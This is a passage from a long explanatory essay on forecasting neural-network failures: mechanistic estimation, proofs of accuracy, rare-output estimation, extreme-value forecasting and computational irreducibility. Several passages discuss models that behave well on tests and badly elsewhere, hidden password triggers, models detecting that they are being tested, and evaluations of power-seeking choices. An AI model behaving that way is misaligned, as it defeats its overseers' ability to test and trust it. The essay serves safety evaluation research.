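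The forecaster saw ten inputs with the trained model's answers, along with the output of one interpretability tool. It had to work out the rule and predict the answers to 90 other inputs. Some of the trained models had learned to give a true explanation of their rule when asked, some a false one, and some none.

If a model explained its behavior truthfully, its explanation was at least as useful for forecasting as any internal tool. If it gave a false explanation or none, gradient-based tools, which estimate how much each field affects the answer, improved the forecasts by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and a method that reads predictions off intermediate layers gave no reliable improvement. Zhong and colleagues found that the outputs of these tools mostly reflected which fields and values were in the input, and gave little information about which ones the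 rule used.

The held-out inputs were new but of the same kind as the others, so this was an easier test than the new parentheses. The rules were also simple, and the researchers knew exactly what there was to find. An automated search through 78 further experiments improved only modestly on the gradient tools. The results come from a small model with planted rules, but they include a comparison with simply asking the model, which many claims about interpretability lack.

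*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for stronger models, a competition based on olympiad mathematics. Entrants are given a problem that a model has solved correctly, and must use the model's internals to predict whether it will still succeed when the problem changes in ways that shouldn't matter, for example with different numbers. The organizers tried two simple methods on an eight-billion-weight model that had ranked among the top three in an earlier competition. A probe on the model's activations was right about 58% of the time and a classifier based on its confidence while reasoning about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The uncertainties were 7.5 and 10 percentage points, so the probe may be no better than chance.

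Agents, which use language models to carry out tasks over many steps, are even harder to predict. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful mechanistic explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. An agent's errors can build up over many actions, and the computation behind them may be spread across many steps and parts of the network. The mechanisms of such failures in realistic settings are still largely unknown, so they are of little use for prediction.

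## Can average behavior and rare failures be calculated without running the network?

It may be possible to predict how many answers a network will get wrong even when nobody can predict which ones. The standard method is Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, are trying to calculate such averages from the weights instead. They have outperformed sampling for wide, shallow networks with random weights, but for trained networks only in a tiny case.

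### Why sampling is the standard

A failure rate is a kind of average. If we score each input 1 when the network fails on it and 0 when it doesn't, the mean score is the probability of failure, *p*. An estimate from *N* random inputs has a typical error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

This formula doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs. With ten thousand runs, we can estimate a rate near 50% to within about half a percentage point, whether the network has ten weights or a trillion. Sampling also requires no understanding of the network, so it is a hard baseline to beat.

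Running the network on random inputs works badly for measuring rare failures. If a network fails on one input in a million, 10,000 runs have a 99% chance of showing no failures, and even a million runs have a 37% chance. It takes about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and about a hundred million to measure the failure rate to within 10%. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate.

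The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing a network's structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10^(−18). Estimating that probability by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but measuring the three conditions separately would take only about three million.

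This shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of catastrophe would be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. To use the shortcut safely, a forecaster has to know which parts of the computation affect one another.

### A calculation by hand

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates a network's average output without running the network on any input. The paper studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to each sum. The function is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network's inputs are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard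 deviation 1.

Here is a small network of this kind, with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

A weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian, and for standard Gaussian inputs its variance is the sum of the squared weights. The number that enters h₁ therefore has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the one that enters h₂ has a standard deviation of 1. When a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ passes through a ReLU, the result averages σ/√(2π). So h₁ averages 5/√(2π), h₂ averages 1/√(2π), and the output averages

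(5 − 2 × 1)/√(2π) = 3/√(2π) ≈ 1.20

This answer is exact and took no samples. The output has a standard deviation of about 2.5, so sampling would need about 63,000 runs for a typical error of 0.01.

Suppose the network has a second hidden layer, which applies another ReLU to h₁ − 2h₂. The shortcut no longer works, because h₁ and h₂ are each exactly zero half the time, so their combination isn't Gaussian. We can still calculate its mean, 1.20, and its variance, 6.29. A Gaussian number with that mean and variance would average 1.71 after the ReLU, but the true average is 1.42.

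When a network has only two inputs, we can find the true value by cutting the plane of possible inputs into wedges in which the network is linear. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, so for larger networks we need an approximation.

### Cumulant propagation

The Gaussian guess is much better in a wide network, because each unit in the second layer adds up hundreds of values, and a sum of many weakly related numbers is usually close to Gaussian. Wu and colleagues improve on the guess by tracking how far the activations differ from a Gaussian.

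They do this with cumulants, which are summary statistics of a distribution. The first cumulant is the mean, and the second cumulants are variances and covariances. The third and higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how a distribution departs from a Gaussian. Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. Epstein proposed a similar method for weather, forecasting its moments instead of running an ensemble.

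Taking weighted sums changes the cumulants in an exactly known way. In the small network, h₁ has a variance of 8.52, h₂ has a variance of 0.34, and their covariance is 0.90, so

Var(h₁ − 2h₂) = 8.52 + 4 × 0.34 − 4 × 0.90 ≈ 6.29

The nonlinear function is where approximation comes in. Wu and colleagues expand it in Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to Gaussian distributions, and keep only the first few terms. If two Gaussian numbers have covariance C, their covariance after the ReLUs is

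a₁a₂C + ½b₁b₂C² + …

where the constants a and b depend only on each number's own mean and variance. The numbers that enter h₁ and h₂ have C = 3. The first term gives 0.75 and the second adds 0.143, for a total of 0.893, which is already close to the exact value of 0.898.

In a network of width *n*, the covariance between two different units is typically around 1/√*n*, so terms with higher powers of C quickly become negligible. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore use a more exact calculation wherever the same unit appears more than once. When they left out this correction and a related one, making the network wider no longer reduced the error.

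### How much computation it saves

To get a mean squared error of ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs. Each run takes about *n*² operations, because each layer has *n*² weights. Up to constant factors, Wu and colleagues prove the following:

| Method | Operations for a mean squared error of ε² |
|---|---|
| Sampling | *n*²/ε² |
| Cumulant propagation, basic version | *n*²/ε² |
| Cumulant propagation, with a more compact way of storing the cumulants | *n*/ε² |

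The best version is faster by a factor of *n*. The theorem applies to networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial nonlinear functions and independent Gaussian weights with variance 2/*n*. It concerns the average error over such networks as the width grows, so it guarantees nothing about any particular network. The target error must also be small, with ε² shrinking at least as fast as 1/*n*² but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof to other functions, including ReLU.

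They tested the method on ReLU networks up to 256 units wide. To find the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion inputs. With two hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were usually 10 to 100 times as efficient, and sometimes more. This advantage held across amounts of computation that differed by a factor of ten million. Sampling that spreads its inputs more evenly was at most about ten times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

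These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, notes that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling does, because the researchers have not seriously tried to make them fast on real hardware.

Depth is a more basic problem. With eight hidden layers, the method lost to sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Wu and colleagues conjecture that with L hidden layers and cumulants up to order K, the error is at most proportional to

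(L/*n*)^K

Tracking one more order multiplies the computation by about *n* and, by this formula, divides the error by *n*/L. The same increase in computation divides sampling's error by *n*. Each additional order therefore worsens the method's error relative to sampling's by a factor of about L, ignoring constants, so higher orders help less in deep networks.

The center and AIcrowd, a website for machine-learning contests, organized a competition to estimate the outputs of deeper networks from their weights. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep in the first phase and 1,024 wide and 16 deep in the second, and the second phase closed on October 17, 2026. By the conjectured formula, one more order would reduce the error by a factor of 8 for the first phase's networks and 64 for the second's.

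### Rare events in random networks

Wu and colleagues also tested rare events by changing the last nonlinear function so that it outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. They gave cumulant propagation about as many operations as sampling uses to run the network 5,695 times.

Estimating a small probability *p* by sampling *N* runs gives a typical relative error of about 1/√(*pN*). At *p* = 1/*N* the error is 100%, no better than always guessing zero. For an event 100 times rarer than that, with a probability of about two in a million, the error is ten times the probability. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% on such events, and it remained better than the other methods until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1/*N*.

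This result shows that understanding the mechanism can predict events too rare to find by testing with the same amount of compute. But the networks had random weights and did nothing useful, and their "failures" came from the tails of nearly Gaussian distributions. In a trained network, a dangerous failure might come from a specific structure built by training, and a calculation that uses only the lowest-order cumulants could miss it.

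### Proving a bound instead

Cumulant propagation gives an estimate, which can be wrong for a particular network. A proof would rule out such an error. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. Each network has a single attention head, which attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by one gives it about 3.4 times as much attention.

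There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so we can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all of them. Knowing the mechanism allows shorter proofs. For example, Gross and colleagues proved that the network must be right about a sequence if it is right about certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers. To check 10, 50, 20, 30, we can check sequences such as 10, 50, 10, 30 and 20, 50, 20, 30. The same simple sequences can be used to check many other sequences.

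| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without tracking which parts vary together | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows show the value of understanding at a fixed length. Suppose one part of a network contributes *y* to a score and another contributes −*y*, where *y* is 0 or 1. The total is always 0. Someone who adds the lowest value of each part, 0 and −1, can guarantee only that the total is at least −1. Knowing that both parts depend on the same *y* raises that guarantee to 0.

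Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of similar length usually gave better guarantees for networks that more closely fitted the simplified account of attention. *Evaluating Explanations* presents such proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation of a network, because a more accurate explanation allows a tighter bound and a simpler one allows a shorter proof.

A proof has to assume that the errors from the part of the network no one can explain combine in the worst possible way. If 100 independent errors are each about 0.01 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum is typically about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short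 explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem would get worse in networks with more layers, where errors have more chances to compound. They suggest that estimates of typical behavior might work better than worst-case guarantees.

### Estimates that can be revised

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes how such estimates should behave. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of the quantity based on those arguments. It treats the parts of a problem as independent unless an argument shows a connection between them.

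One of their examples is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Before any digits are known, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate for all twenty is 90. Calculating that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

Christiano and colleagues argue that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If the next argument can be expected to raise the estimate, the estimate should already be higher. They formalize this idea in several ways, some of which face computational barriers. For example, they show that even for the seemingly simple problem of estimating the average product of correlated Gaussian variables, calculating a linear estimate with the desired kind of accuracy is intractable under standard assumptions. They do not have a general estimator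 with the properties they want.

Such an estimator would use test results differently than a sampler does. Suppose a network takes *n* bits as input, a simple argument gives an estimated average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. The Alignment Research Center wants an estimator that returns 100/2^*n*, because the tests cover only 100 of the 2^*n* inputs. If the network outputs 1 on every input, the estimator would need an explanation of why before it could return 1.

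The center is this cautious because it is worried about networks that behave well on tests and badly elsewhere. For such a network, good behavior on the tested inputs would be poor evidence about its behavior on other inputs. The same caution looks extreme for an ordinary network.

### The matching sampling principle

The center conjectures that estimates from structure can always do at least as well as sampling if they have the right explanation to work from. It calls this the matching sampling principle. For every network design there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights an explanation not much longer than the weights themselves. Given the explanation and as much computing time as 1/ε² runs of the network, the estimator's mean squared error should be at most

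ε² × (variance of the network's output)

which is what sampling achieves. As stated so far, the conjecture has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the right average. The full version therefore requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, too many for the explanation to list the answers.

The conjecture rests on the idea that any large departure from a simple estimate must have a cause. Suppose a simple estimate of a circuit's average output is 0.5, but sampling gives 0.49. Several parts of the circuit may use the same inputs, which makes them correlated, and the explanation can include this correlation. Or the output may depend only on the first ten input bits and equal 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then identify those ten bits, and the estimator can try every combination.

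An explanation may exist but be impossible to find, so another version of the conjecture holds that an algorithm that tracks the training process could build the explanation alongside the network, in about as much time as training takes. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a reason to use the training process and not just the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no efficient analysis of the weights alone could explain how the network works.

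Wu and colleagues state the conjecture broadly, proposing that mechanistic estimation can match any other method of estimation if it is given the history of how a network's weights came about. They note that this is a bold claim. It would imply, for example, that we could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of the networks' strategies, without having them play.

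Most of the evidence so far comes from problems without learned structure, such as random networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that compete with sampling on random logic puzzles and some problems in geometry and algebra. The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so it is not always clear what would count as a counterexample.

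These explanations also need not make sense to people. The center expects them to be written in a formal language for an algorithm to use, and possibly to be as long as the network. A person might learn nothing from reading them except the final estimate. They would still count as mechanistic understanding in the sense used here, because they would be more usable than the weights alone.

### Trained networks

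The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes attempts to do the same for very small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and update an internal state. The networks are trained to find the position of the second-largest number.

| Weights | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Estimate from the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Much more efficient than sampling |
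| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

With two numbers, the network only has to say which is smaller. A perfect network would change its answer exactly where the numbers are equal, along a diagonal line in the plane of possible inputs. The researchers found from the weights that the network's actual boundary is tilted very slightly from this line, by about one part in 2¹¹. It errs only on inputs between the two lines. Since Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the center, the error rate is the share of a circle that these slivers cover:

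1/(2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the measured rate, which sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to show. The calculation is a small but complete example of forecasting a trained network's rare failure from its mechanism. It also identifies the inputs on which the network will fail.

The researchers made much less progress on a network with 432 weights. They identified a unit that stores the largest number so far and others that compute the largest number with one position left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that solves the task with 99% accuracy. But they could not explain most of the trained network's other units, or how the small errors in their account add up, so they have no good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. A plausible description of what parts of a network do can therefore be far from sufficient for predicting how often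 the network fails.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network. They calculated the difference between the outputs of a network of width 8 and those of a random network of width 16, and adjusted the smaller network's weights to reduce it. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on samples. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as the weights stopped being random.

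In trained networks, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and the method would need guidance about which ones to track. The center hopes to extract this guidance during training and update it at every step. It has made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that the center does not yet fully understand any nontrivial problem that requires identifying such structure.

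### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have also tried less ambitious ways to estimate how often trained language models produce rare outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls this problem low probability estimation. The paper estimates how often a small transformer will rank a particular rare token first when prompts are drawn from a formally defined distribution.

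"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two ways to estimate how often a model outputs a rare token. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary prompts and calculates the estimate from that distribution. Importance sampling searches for prompts that produce the token, then corrects for how much more often the search finds them than they would normally occur. Both methods beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better, even though it relies more on running the model.

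Activation extrapolation can fail because it assumes independence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examines one such method for estimating probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The method splits each recorded activation into a part that favors the target token and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder, treating the two as independent. Recording activations on a thousand prompts yields a million artificial activations, some of which may produce the rare token.

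Recombining the two parts is valid if they are independent. The method first transforms the activations to make the parts uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. For example, a Gaussian variable with mean 0 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square completely. If the activations aren't Gaussian, the recombined activations may be ones the model never produces, and the estimate will be biased.

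Importance sampling has since become practical for estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of a model by steering its activations, samples answers from it, and reweights each answer *o* by

(probability of *o* in the original model) / (probability of *o* in the unsafe model)

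Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe version does so once in five. Of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful. Their average weight is 1/2,000, so the estimate is 100 × (1/2,000)/500, which is one in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

The paper reports estimating probabilities of this size with 500 samples. The method uses knowledge of the model's internals to decide where to sample, then runs the model to estimate the probability. It can still underestimate the risk if the original model can fail in a way that the unsafe version rarely does.

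### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take a rival approach that needs no account of the mechanism. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they forecast how a model will behave on a large number of queries from its behavior on a few hundred. They rely on the fact that a query may have a small chance of producing a bad answer even if it seems harmless when tried once. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability.

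They measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test query and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p*. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums, implies that under fairly general conditions the highest values of a random quantity follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, for which the share S of queries with scores above ψ satisfies

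log S(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

when ψ is large. They fit the constants *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. In *n* queries, the worst one should be near the score that a share 1/*n* of queries exceed. Setting S to 1/*n* and solving for *p* gives a power law:

−log *p* = C*n*^(−*k*)

where *k* = −1/*a* and C is another constant.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100 million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The power of ten has halved from 8 to 4. If the law holds, it will halve again with each tenfold increase in queries:

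| Queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^(−8) (measured) |
| 1,000 | 10^(−4) (measured) |
| 10,000 | 10^(−2) (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 10^(−1) (forecast) |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see no bad answers. The forecast is that, among 100,000 users' queries, there will be one that gets a bad answer one out of every ten times it is asked.

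Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

### How accurate are these forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models with up to 100,000 queries per topic. Some queries asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances. In other tests, the researchers gave the model a role in the system prompt and measured how likely it was to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

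The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a specific harmful output for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one specific harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
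| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten, so the rest must include some very large misses. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they make a model look safer than it is. The extreme-value method underestimated the worst query's risk in 34% of cases, and the bell-curve method did so in 72%.

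Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact output, which can be calculated in a single forward pass. But a model can express the same instructions in many ways, so in a smaller test Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether that query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

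The forecasts assume that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption fails if an attacker adapts to the model or users find a new purpose for it. The test set must also be large enough for its ten worst queries to show the pattern of the tail. If one query in a million triggers a failure through a separate mechanism, such as a secret password, the worst of 1,000 ordinary queries would not reveal it. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had measured, while a popular model receives billions of queries.

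An estimate calculated from a network's mechanism could in principle find the password, and anyone could recalculate it for a new distribution of inputs without collecting new examples. But the calculation needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and no one has a formula for what people will ask a chatbot. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes learning this distribution from real queries while still analyzing the model mechanistically. It treats the two differently because training may have optimized the model to look good to its developers, but nothing has optimized the queries that way. ARC has done little concrete work on this so far. For language models in use today, the available ways to forecast rare failures are therefore extrapolation and importance sampling, both of which still require running the model.

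## Is a network's behavior computationally irreducible?

Forecasting a language model's rare failures still requires running the model, and some critics of interpretability doubt that better methods will change this. They argue that a large network's behavior is computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find the result with less work than carrying out every step. If they are right, an exact forecast from the network's mechanism would take as much computation as running the network.

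The idea of computational irreducibility comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who began studying very simple programs called cellular automata in the early 1980s. A few rows of a cellular automaton are enough to show what a shortcut is.

### A rule with a shortcut and a rule without one

The simplest cellular automata consist of a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), and a rule that colors every cell in the next row according to the three cells above it. Three cells can have eight combinations of colors, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. If *p*, *q* and *r* are the cells above on the left, in the center and on the right, two of these rules are

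rule 150: new cell = *p* + *q* + *r* (mod 2)

rule 30: new cell = *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr* (mod 2)

"Mod 2" means that the new cell is 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. The rules differ only in the term *qr*, which is 1 when the center and right cells are both black. Here are their first six rows, starting from a single black cell:

| Row | Rule 150 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `00000100000` | `00000100000` |
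| 2 | `00001110000` | `00001110000` |
| 3 | `00010101000` | `00011001000` |
| 4 | `00110101100` | `00110111100` |
| 5 | `01000100010` | `01100100010` |
| 6 | `11101110111` | `11011110111` |

Rule 150 only adds, so the effects of different cells add up. After four steps, the single black cell has become three black cells spaced four apart, as row 5 shows. After 8 steps, 16 steps or any other power of two, it also becomes three black cells, spaced as far apart as the number of steps. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so we can get from the first row to the state a million steps later in seven jumps.

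Some single cells are even easier to predict. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) gives a formula for the column just left of the center. A cell there is black if its row number, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros, and white otherwise. Row 6 is 110 in binary, which ends in one zero, so its cell is black, as in the table. In binary, 1,000,000 ends in six zeros, so the cell in that row is white.

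This doesn't work for rule 30, because the term *qr* means that the effect of two black cells together is no longer the sum of their separate effects. The obvious way to find the center cell of row *n* is to run the rule, which takes about *n*² cell updates. Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether any method can find that cell with less than about *n* units of work. He had already tried statistical tests and trained neural networks to predict the center column, without success. Of the column's first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black, so someone can estimate the proportion of black cells very well and still do no better than a coin toss at predicting any particular cell.

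Failing to find a shortcut for a long time doesn't prove that none exists. Until the 1990s, mathematicians assumed that nobody could calculate a distant digit of π without calculating all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way, although reaching the *n*th digit still takes at least *n* units of work. Wolfram strongly suspects that rule 30 is irreducible but has no proof, and he notes that most known proofs of how much work a computation needs are weak. He nevertheless conjectures in *A New Kind of Science* that almost any system whose behavior is not obviously simple will tend to be irreducible.

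### How irreducibility differs from chaos

Unlike chaos, which is about how fast errors grow, irreducibility is about how much computation a forecast takes. According to Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science*, chaos theory showed that a forecaster needs the exact starting conditions as well as the rules, but irreducibility would be an obstacle even for a forecaster who had both.

A chaotic system can still have a shortcut that avoids simulating every step. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole-number part, and repeat. Errors double at every step, so a starting error of one part in a trillion makes the forecast useless after about 40 steps. But if the starting number is exactly 0.137, a million steps later it is exactly 0.512. After *n* steps, the three decimal digits are the last three digits of 137 × 2^*n*, and repeated squaring gives the power of 2 for a million steps in about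 25 multiplications.

In Rule 30, by contrast, the first row is known exactly and each cell has only two possible values. There are no measurement or rounding errors, so the only obstacle to predicting a later row is the amount of computation required.

Chaos, or the sudden splits that occur in a language model's text, can ruin a forecast based on a slightly wrong description of the model. If the model's behavior were computationally irreducible, even an exact description would not let us predict the text with much less computation than running the model.

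### Wolfram's view of neural networks

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram applied these ideas to trained systems. He replaced neural networks with "rule arrays", cellular automata where each position in each row can use either of two rules. To train an array, he repeatedly switched the rule at one random position and kept the change unless it made the result worse.

In one test, the goal was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. Training found many different arrays that did this. A person can solve the problem by putting one copy of the second rule in the right place, but training usually found arrays that looked random instead. In another test, 50,000 attempted changes produced an array that came close to computing a simple mathematical function, but again Wolfram could see no mechanism. He could follow how the arrays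 he designed by hand to compute a given function worked, but they were considerably larger than the ones training found.

Wolfram concluded that training picks out some complicated computation that happens to give the right results, rather than building a structured mechanism, much as someone might build a wall from whatever stones are lying around. He therefore expects no general explanation of how trained networks work, and he thinks making a system understandable means giving up some of its power. He does allow for "pockets" of reducibility, where simple laws hold. The smooth curves of large training runs are one example, but he doubts that they will necessarily reveal how a network processes information.

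These experiments show that training can succeed without producing a visible mechanism, but not that there is no mechanism to find. Someone looking at the clock network's weights would probably not notice the rotating hands either, but a Fourier transform reveals them, and a one-line formula then describes what the network does. Wolfram judged his arrays mostly from pictures and did not prove that any of them was irreducible. He also trained them by random changes instead of gradient descent, and the two methods may favor different solutions.

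### The argument against interpretability

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post from late 2022, uses irreducibility to argue that studying a network's internals is unlikely to make advanced AI safe. The argument has three premises:

1. Predicting an irreducible process exactly takes as much computation as running it.
2. An advanced AI agent acting in its environment is an irreducible process.
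3. Predictions that are useful for safety have to be exact.

If all three are true, interpretability can't provide useful safety predictions with less computation than running the agent takes. The post does not explicitly state the need for exactness. It says that coarse-grained models can make reliable predictions about irreducible systems, but that these predictions are limited in scope and will probably come from fields like game theory, not from studying circuits. It recommends relying on simple safety plans, such as restricting what an agent can do.

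The case for calling AI agents irreducible rests on an analogy with ecology. The post quotes work by Beckage and colleagues, who give three reasons why ecosystems are irreducible: nobody can list in advance which features of a species' surroundings will matter, ecological communities are very complex, and living things can create situations that never existed before. The post says all three probably apply to large AI systems. It also cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from the bottom up, as a warning against trying to predict such a system from its parts.

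### Running the agent is not a perfect forecast either

The claim about computation is true almost by definition, but saving computation isn't the only reason to want a forecast. If a developer runs an agent to find out whether it will do something harmful, the agent may do it. One reader asked in the comments how anyone could test a model for deception without giving it a chance to deceive. Another pointed out that researchers can examine a network's weights before running it, so even incomplete information from the weights would be useful.

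According to the post, the most efficient way to predict an agent is to run it "in that exact environment." Nobody has that environment before release, so developers can only test the agent in one that resembles it. The agent may behave differently when real users make requests that the testers didn't think of, or when it can tell that it is being tested. Neither testing nor interpretability can therefore predict behavior exactly, and it is more useful to compare their forecasts with each other than with a perfect one.

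A commenter sympathetic to the post argued that some dangers arise only from an agent's interaction with the world, so no one could identify them from the agent's internals. That seems right for the exact course of events. Studying an agent's weights can't reveal what a website will contain next month, although it might show how the agent tends to respond to certain kinds of content.

### Does a neural network fit the definition?

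Nobody has proved that any trained language model is irreducible, and the analogy with ecology doesn't settle the question. In the comments, one reader noted that all sciences apart from fundamental physics depend on coarse-grained models, and that these models predict new situations poorly in ecology but quite well in chemistry. Networks are very complicated, like ecosystems, but researchers can repeat an experiment on them exactly, as they can with chemical systems. The same reader objected that the word "irreducible" implies a yes-or-no question, when what matters is how hard a system is to predict.

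Computational irreducibility fits a single forward pass especially badly. It describes how the work of prediction grows as a process takes more steps, but a forward pass always has the same number of layers. For a given length of text, it takes the same amount of computation whether the question is easy or hard. A model with a billion weights needs roughly two billion operations per token, since each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A modern processor does that in a small fraction of a second, so there is little reason to want a shortcut for a single token, whether or not one exists.

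Irreducibility is a more serious concern when a model reasons at length. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so it can carry out as many steps of a computation as it has room to write down. If a model correctly writes out the first 1,000 rows of rule 30, anyone who could predict the last row without going through the steps would have found a shortcut for rule 30.

Even if the task is irreducible, understanding the mechanism could save a lot of computation, because the network carries out the task very inefficiently. The triangle of cells in those 1,000 rows contains exactly a million cells. If the model has a billion weights and writes one cell per token, it performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. A researcher who discovered that the model was applying rule 30 step by step could produce the same text with a short program that makes about a million cell updates, reducing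 the work by a factor of roughly two billion.

This example is unusually favorable, because the model follows a simple rule without making mistakes. When a model plans a business trip or writes a legal argument, there may be no short program that produces the same text. But the example shows that a network can have a description that takes less computation to run, even if it performs an irreducible task or its output looks complicated.

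### Does a useful prediction have to be exact?

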